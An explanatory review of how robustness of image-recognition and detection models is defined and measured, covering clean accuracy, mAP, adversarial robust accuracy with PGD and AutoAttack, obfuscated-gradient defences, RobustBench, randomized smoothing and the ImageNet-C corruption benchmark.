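# Robustness of AI perception and the indicators used to measure it

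## What robustness means and how it becomes a single number

Learned perception is software that learns from examples to recognise or locate things in images or other sensor data. Cars use it to find pedestrians, clinics to grade scans and event organisers to count crowds. Developers train a model on one collection of labelled images and score it on a separate collection, called the test set. The share of correct answers on the unaltered test set is the model's clean accuracy. Robustness is how well the system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions change, for instance when fog comes in, a garage fits a different camera or someone puts a sticker on a road sign.

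People who must approve a perception system, or choose between two, want key performance indicators (KPIs), the few measured figures on which they can base the decision. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) uses KPIs as statistical evidence in an assurance case for highly automated driving (HAD) that relies on deep neural networks (DNNs). An assurance case is a structured argument that a vehicle meets its safety goals. It holds only within the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for.

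### Attack, corruption and shift

Researchers do not agree on what "robust" means. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) set out to reconcile the terminology across fields. After analysing 560 papers, they called the notion "ill-defined". Even "performance", which is supposed to hold steady, meant accuracy in some papers and running time or precision in others. The general definition they report requires a model's performance to be insensitive to errors in its own parameters, which does not fit well with a test where the model stays fixed and the weather changes. The EU AI Act and technical standards use other wordings. For perception, it helps to distinguish three meanings.

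One kind of robustness is resistance to attack. A perturbation is any controlled change that a tester makes to an input, and an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Tocchetti and colleagues list the usual ways to measure the size of such a change. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 and another by 4. The L0 distance is the number of changed values (2), the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance (5), and the L∞ distance is the largest single change (4). After setting a limit on one of these distances, testers can report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the limit. A stronger attack developed later can lower that figure. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a guarantee that the classification stays the same for any input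 within a given range.

Robustness can also mean tolerance of corruptions, which are non-malicious perturbations that imitate noise, blur, weather or image compression. Tocchetti and colleagues consider corruptions more likely than attacks in the real world, but found that much of the literature defines synthetic attacks and defences against them, which may not carry over to real operating conditions.

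The remaining meaning is stability under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Sämann and colleagues give the example of a network trained on European-looking cities that loses accuracy in Asia. A new lens or a changed mounting angle can have a similar effect.

The terms "robustness", "generalization" and "distribution shift" overlap. Sämann and colleagues put raindrops and dead insects on the lens under "lack of robustness", together with adversarial stickers, but put different weather and lighting under "lack of generalization". Tocchetti and colleagues treat a corrupted test set as a case of distribution shift. In practice, a tester who corrupts images artificially still has the clean original of each one, so any drop in performance comes from the corruption. Photographs from a new city have no such originals to compare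 against, and some of the drop may simply reflect harder photographs.

### Why a high clean score settles little

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, that did as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Another model, for diagnosing pneumonia, owed its score partly to incidental details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot expose this kind of reliance, because the same details appear in both.

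*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrates this more systematically. It compares predictors that do equally well on held-out data and differ only in arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). On stress tests, performance dropped more for some predictors than for others, so a developer could not tell from the clean score which sort of predictor a training run had produced.

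*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 corruptions at three levels of severity and found much the same. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted versions, and the models ranked differently by clean error, corrupted error and relative loss.

Tocchetti and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Miller and others, who found a strong correlation between performance on ordinary and on shifted data over a wide range of models and shifts. Both findings can be true. When models range from poor to excellent, those that do better on ordinary data may well do better on shifted data too. But the correlation is not much help in choosing among a few models with nearly equal scores on ordinary data, which is the choice a buyer is likely to face.

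### ImageNet and the basic scores

Much of the testing of image classifiers is based on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard benchmark. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers checked the labels. Each image has only one label, even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, so the organisers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses (top-5). The stricter top-1 score accepts only the most confident guess. A model whose first guess is right on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images has a top-1 accuracy of 80%. In the average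 category, the object fills 35.8% of the picture, far more than a pedestrian at braking distance would.

A detector has to locate objects as well as identify them. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10×10-pixel object inside a predicted box of 20×20 pixels. The overlap is 100 pixels and the total area is 400, so the IoU is 0.25. The usual rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and would reject this box, although it is off by only about 5 pixels in each dimension, roughly the average error of a human annotator. The organisers therefore loosened the rule for very small objects.

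Two ratios can be calculated once it is clear which boxes count as hits. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that are hits. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are hits, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 3/5 = 0.6. If the developer keeps only the two most confident boxes, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.5.

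Average precision removes that arbitrary cut-off by averaging precision over the levels of recall. The simplest version takes the precision each time the detector finds another pedestrian (1/1, 2/2, 3/4), counts 0 for the one it never finds, and averages these values: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard summary score for object detectors, is the mean of average precision over all classes. If the same detector reaches 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80, or 80 on a scale of 100.

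### Five choices behind an indicator

Freiesleben and Grote offer a definition of robustness exact enough to calculate with. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M*, within a domain *D* and a tolerance *α*, if and only if

$$d\big(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

Here *d* is the distance between the target's normal value and its value when the modifier is *m*. For example, if the target is a detector's score, the modifier is the weather and the domain is fog, snow and darkness, then the condition is that the score never changes by more than *α*. To turn this condition into a published indicator, someone has to choose the changes to test, the base metric, how to combine the results, the baseline for comparison and the pass threshold. Two imaginary detectors show how much the indicator depends on these choices.

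| Detector | Clean | Fog | Snow | Darkness | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 78 | 24 | 60 |

Both average 60, yet B is nearly blind at night.

The first choice that affects the result is the set of changes to test. Without darkness on the list, B wins by 78 to 60. With a second dark condition, say an unlit tunnel with the same scores, B's average falls to 51 and A wins. Real lists differ by more than that. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the best-known set began with fifteen corruptions at five severities and grew to nineteen in an adaptation for object detection, while a related set has twenty that follow the geometry of the scene. These differences matter because some corruptions do much more harm than others. In Hasan and Peng's tests, blurring the far field raised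 counting error by 98.75% on average and a cast shadow raised it by 11.5%, so a list with many shadows would make any model look more robust.

Severity labels are also an unreliable guide to how much a change will hurt a model's performance. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A strong reduction in brightness lowered the scores of nine of these models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest setting of "glass blur" lowered them by 8.1. Some changes also alter the right answer. Seven of Hasan and Peng's corruptions crop, warp or cover the scene, so they had to remove from the labels any heads that were no longer visible. Otherwise, the models would have lost marks for missing them.

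Whether a loss shows up in the score can depend on the base metric. If a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and the predicted box is the right size but one pixel too far to the side, the IoU is 9/11, or 0.82. If fog pushes the box to three pixels off, the IoU drops to 7/13, or 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the box still counts as correct and the score doesn't change, but with a threshold of 0.75, it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed. Papers therefore often report mAP twice, once at an IoU of 0.5 and once averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) does so for four detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on corrupted images from COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. All four detectors' scores fall steadily as the corruption gets more severe.

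*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises a deeper objection, that measuring robustness with ordinary task scores such as accuracy has no theoretical justification. For vehicles, the problem is also practical. Sämann and colleagues distinguish an error of the network, such as a missed object, from a failure of the whole system, such as needless braking, and not every error leads to a failure. A score on stored images cannot capture these failures, because observing them requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs change its next inputs, as in driving.

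Under Freiesleben and Grote's "for all", only the worst case counts. With a tolerance of 25 points, A is robust because it never loses more than 20, and B is not because it loses 56 in the dark. An average lets B's better results in fog and snow offset its loss in the dark, and it treats the three conditions as equally common. If darkness made up only a tenth of the bad conditions on some route, B's weighted score would be 72.6 against A's 60, and an operator might reasonably prefer B there, provided that it isn't used at night.

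The worst case is also a flawed measure, because a single unusual condition can determine it. Saxena and colleagues found that turning a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of their 42 corruptions at high severity, though few cameras are mounted upside down. Their results also show that the ranking of real models can depend on the measure used. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop of the nine models, 33.9 points, but only 6 of the 133 altered settings lowered its accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller worst drop, 30.5 points, but 13 such settings. An easy remedy is to report results for each slice, meaning each subset of the test data that shares a describable property, such as pedestrians at night, which would make B's weakness visible.

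Readers most easily overlook the choice of baseline. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific questions about images, uses relative loss, which is 1 minus the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy. For both A and B, that is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A third detector, C, scores 50 on clean images and averages 45 in bad conditions. Its relative loss is only 0.10, so it ranks as the most robust of the three, even though it finds less than A and B in every condition except darkness, where B does worse. Hasan and Peng warn of this effect and report clean error, corrupted error and relative loss side by side. The same added error also produces a larger relative loss when the clean error is small. The median clean error of their models was about 8 people on one data set and 63 on another, so miscounting by 8 more people doubles the error on the first and adds 13% on the second.

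One can instead divide each error by a fixed reference model's error, as Hasan and Peng also do. If a detector's error is 100 minus its score and the reference scores 70, 70 and 40 in fog, snow and darkness, A's average ratio is 1.11 and B's is 0.91. Lower is better, so B ranks higher. With a reference that scores 50, 50 and 70, the same detectors average 0.98 and 1.14, and A ranks higher.

Whether a model passes also depends on the threshold. Saxena and colleagues call a failure severe when accuracy drops by more than a tenth of its clean value, which is 8 points for A and B. By this definition, A fails severely in all three conditions and B in one. If the threshold is 25 points, A never fails and B still fails once. Both models pass if the requirement is an average accuracy of 60%, but only B fails if the requirement is at least 50% in every condition. Freiesleben and Grote point out that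 the right tolerance depends on the use: a model that supports clinical decisions should have a much tighter tolerance than one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

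## Accuracy under deliberate attack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Robust accuracy applies the "for all" in Freiesleben and Grote's definition to every test image separately. An image counts as correct only if no permitted change to it makes the model give a wrong answer. For a classifier *f* and *n* test images *x* with correct labels *y*, the formula is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

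The term after the minimum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image scores 0 if even one change *δ* produces a wrong answer.

The limit *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 in the L∞ distance. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as values from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values by at most 8, which people hardly notice. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255.

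### How an attack searches for an error

Nobody can try every permitted change. With 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, the number of variants of one CIFAR-10 image has 3,780 digits. Testers instead search with the same mathematics that trains the model. In training, a computer works out how the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) responds to each of the model's weights. This list of responses is the gradient, and the computer uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for the pixel values and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises. The most popular method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

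$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *L* is the loss and *η* is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction each value should move, and *P* moves any value beyond the limit back to it. If a step takes our red value from 120 to 131, *P* sets it back to 128. This is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights.

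Such small changes can cause an error because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of the 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Changing one value by 8/255 changes the total by only 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the total, lowers it by 0.96.

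If an attack finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on that image. If the attack finds none, such an image may still exist. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with 50 images on the project page of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. The model classifies 46 of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 92%. A first attack causes errors on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, for a robust accuracy of 54%. A second attack with a different loss causes an error on one more image, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%.

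The gap in accuracy between two attacks can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can score well by making the gradient useless without fixing the model's errors. For example, it might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 20 before classification. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a value from 129 to 131 changes the rounded value from 120 to 140, and an attacker who finds such changes without the gradient can still cause an error.

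Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes of this effect and a way around each. For steps like rounding, they ran the real defence forwards but computed the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For defences that transform the image at random, so that the gradient differs on every run, they averaged the gradient over many runs. For defences that pass the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, they rewrote the problem in terms of variables that made the loop unnecessary.

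Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limit that each original paper had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Three of these figures (two of the zeros and the 9%) are for defences tested alone, although their inventors had proposed combining them with adversarial training.

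Adversarial training was also the basis of the two defences that did not hide the gradient. It builds the attack into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful change to each training image, usually with PGD. The outer part then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. The best-known version, by Madry and others, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. The training can fail if the inner search is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a variant that uses less compute by training against a one-step attack. At a limit of 8/255, it had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

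To help others notice hidden gradients, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model's weights do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some images even when there is no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient-based search missed.
- Raising the limit does not make attacks more successful.

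The researchers who proposed the gradient obfuscation checklist cautioned that it might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence that showed none of the listed signs as sound. They argue that the checklist can't serve as a conclusive test. A defender has to show that no attack works, so a critic needs to find only one that does.

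### AutoAttack

Many of the inflated scores came from researchers who had attacked their own defences with badly chosen settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built a test with no settings to choose. One of the two weaknesses they found in ordinary PGD is its fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

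The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose the model's raw scores for three classes are 10, 9 and 4, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 73%, and the gradient is useful. If the developer multiplies all scores by 1,000, the model still gives the same answer to every image, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. That ratio is (10 − 9)/(10 − 4) = 1/6 both before and after the multiplication.

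*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in two models that classify marks on ballots. The models were so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero. A modified form of Croce and Hein's loss solved the problem.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD, run with each of the two losses, with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Researchers have continued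 to look for better attacks, and *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) presents a single attack that can outperform earlier single attacks.

### RobustBench's rules and leaders

RobustBench grew out of the AutoAttack results and ranks defended models by robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues admit a model only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its computation involves no randomness, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but a developer whose product randomly crops its input can't get a score. Anyone may submit an adaptive attack, which is a stronger attack designed for a particular model, and the ranking then uses the lowest known robust accuracy.

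In April 2026, the top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. On ImageNet at 4/255, the project page of Croce and colleagues listed MIMIR first in May 2026, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Ordinary models have 0% robust accuracy on both tests. The competition seems to have slowed, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026).

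AutoAttack overrates some of the listed models, as later attacks have shown:

| Model | Test | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse | ImageNet | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Developers add MeanSparse to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It would rank first on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet if only AutoAttack were used. Attacks with BPDA, the method from 2018, moved it down to second on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and it is third on ImageNet. The original paper, *MeanSparse* (2024), called AutoAttack results "highly consistent" with negligible variability, which may well be true, but repeating an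 attack does not reveal the errors that it misses every time. Bunzel still used the uncorrected scores in 2026 and named MeanSparse the most robust model in every category.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar case outside the leaderboard, involving defences that compress and restore an image to remove the attacker's changes. One did well against attacks that used its own gradient but failed against BPDA. Another, which restored more realistic images, withstood all the attacks fairly well, so the robustness of such defences isn't necessarily illusory.

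Small differences in rank mean little even without such corrections. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40, which raised scores by about 0.5%. The fourth and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 list are 0.38 points apart.

The ranking is also a poor guide to how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked model's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the ordinary model in the same table and 5.8 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model Bunzel found. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the networks and training data differ. Bunzel's ImageNet comparison is more informative because he matched all 30 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or nearly the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average.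 For CIFAR-100, he found only ten direct matches, with an average loss of 14 points.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate replaces the search for errors with a proof that none exists within a given distance. The method that made this feasible for ImageNet is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. The developer takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value, records the answer and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the most frequent answer. If the most frequent class has probability *p*_A and the runner-up *p*_B, no change with an L2 distance below *R* can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

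$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Suppose *σ* is 0.25, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99% of the noisy copies are labeled "stop sign". The runner-up label can have at most 1%, so *R* = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

The formula works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. After a shift of 0.3, which is 1.2 standard deviations, at least Φ(2.33 − 1.2) = 87% of the copies must still be classified as "stop sign". At 0.58, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the most common label could change.

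In practice, the tester must estimate *p*_A from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, a tester who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of error can claim only that *p*_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 0.95 for the same *σ*.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the chosen one. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5. This figure is not comparable with the leader's 59.68% on RobustBench, because the two measures allow different changes to the image. Within an L2 distance of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a typical 224×224 image by about a third of a step each. RobustBench allows a change of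 four steps to every value, which gives an L2 distance of 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only this L2 region and that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* measures the strength of an attack by the radius within which the smoothed classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong answer. Labels reveal such errors in a test, but in use there are no labels to show that a certified answer is wrong.

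Clean accuracy falls mainly because of the noise. A larger *σ* would give a larger radius if *p*_A stayed the same, but the noise also hides the details that distinguish one class from another. Models with other kinds of proof lose clean accuracy too. The CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench includes a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, a far narrower range than any known for the leader. However, its clean accuracy is just 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary model. Part of that gap is probably because the network has only five layers.

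### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

One objection to these figures is that hardly anyone would attack a camera system this way. The attacker would need the model's weights and control over each pixel after the camera has recorded it, and someone with that much access to a car could do harm more easily in other ways. A sticker on a road sign changes a small part of the picture by much more than the 8/255 limit allows.

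Resistance to tiny changes also does not carry over reliably to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all corruption types in the same collection, but someone using the leaderboard to choose a model for heavy fog would still have chosen the wrong one. Adversarially trained models can also be weak against changed backgrounds. Results even depend on how tiny changes are measured. For ten leading RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points once the worst result across several distance measures counts.

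The best argument for worst-case tests is that they find failures no average would reveal. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is right on 94.78% of clean images and 73.46% of corrupted ones, yet an attacker can make it fail on every image. Some people also have a motive to attack, for instance where software reads ballots, and there it would be reckless to assume that they will never obtain the model's weights.

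The argument supports using robust accuracy to expose weak defences, but not to estimate how often a system will fail. The CIFAR-10 leader, which scores 73.71%, misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images and another 20% only when someone searches for an alteration that causes an error. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it will misclassify a quarter of the images it is given.

AutoAttack is of little use to a buyer choosing among models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, uses milder attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy, leaving almost no differences to rank them by.

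## Accuracy on corrupted images and the ImageNet-C score

A buyer choosing among ordinary models needs a milder test than AutoAttack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the most widely used test of this kind. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 3.75 million test images. Unlike robust accuracy, the ImageNet-C score is an average over a fixed list of corruptions and severities.

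A program generates all the corruptions. Gaussian noise imitates the noise in a photograph taken in poor light, impulse noise imitates the effect of bit errors, and elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Where possible, the program varies the corruption from image to image. For example, each foggy image has its own fog cloud.

Developers may train on any images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. For tuning models, they supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

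### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

To put easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E* is the share of wrong first guesses for corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error (CE) and its mean over the 15 corruptions (mCE) are

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}\qquad\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

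Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better. These are AlexNet's error rates, averaged over the five severities:

| Family | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

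Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of the images in fog and 40% of those with altered brightness. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates gives a corruption error of 40/81.9 = 49% for fog and 40/56.5 = 71% for brightness. The brightness score is much worse because AlexNet made fewer errors on those images. For the same reason, ten fewer errors per hundred images lower the corruption error by 12 percentage points for fog and 18 for brightness.

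An mCE of 70 therefore doesn't mean a model gets 70% of the images wrong. A model that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that any baseline would work, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE would be an ordinary average error rate.

Their other score, relative mCE, counts only the errors that the corruption adds to the clean error:

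$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Relative mCE is also the mean over the 15 corruptions. If the model in the example has a clean error of 25%, it loses 15 points of accuracy in each condition. AlexNet, with a clean error of 43.5%, loses 38.4 points in fog but only 13.0 in altered brightness. The model's relative corruption error is therefore 39 for fog and 115 for brightness, a much larger gap than between its corruption errors of 49 and 71.

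### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of networks trained only on clean ImageNet images, including these:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
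| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE rose slightly. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives an average error of about 61% on corrupted images, compared with 79% for AlexNet. Error on corrupted images therefore fell by 18 points, but error on clean images fell by 20, so corruption raised the error rate by 37 points for ResNet-50, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the networks had become more accurate in general, and that their robustness to corruption had barely changed.

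Results for some individual corruptions differ from the averages. ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy than AlexNet when brightness was altered (a relative corruption error of 62) and much more under elastic distortion (146). The conclusion also applies only to the networks up to ResNet, because ResNeXt-101, a larger network of a later design, improved on both scores.

ResNet-50 has a better mCE than ResNet-18 but a worse relative mCE. Like relative loss, relative mCE can favour a weaker model, which has fewer right answers to lose. A model that got everything wrong would have a perfect relative mCE of 0. By contrast, mCE also counts the errors that a model would make on clean images. Relative mCE is therefore less useful to a buyer than to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps specifically with corruption or just makes the model more accurate.

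### Raising the score without general robustness

Many developers improve their scores through data augmentation, adding altered copies of the images to the training data. They normally leave out any alteration that is also an ImageNet-C corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with various alterations and tested them on motion blur, which was absent from their training. Models trained on geometric alterations, such as shifts, did far better than the baseline, while models trained on colour changes did not improve. The training program superimposed several altered copies of each image, and an image superimposed on shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

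To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in its last internal layer. Two alterations count as similar if they cause similar changes. They drew 100,000 samples for each of 512 combinations of nine basic alterations and found the sample closest to each corruption. The closer that sample was, the lower the trained model's error tended to be, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They used the closest sample because a network needs only a few similar examples in training to handle a corruption well. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

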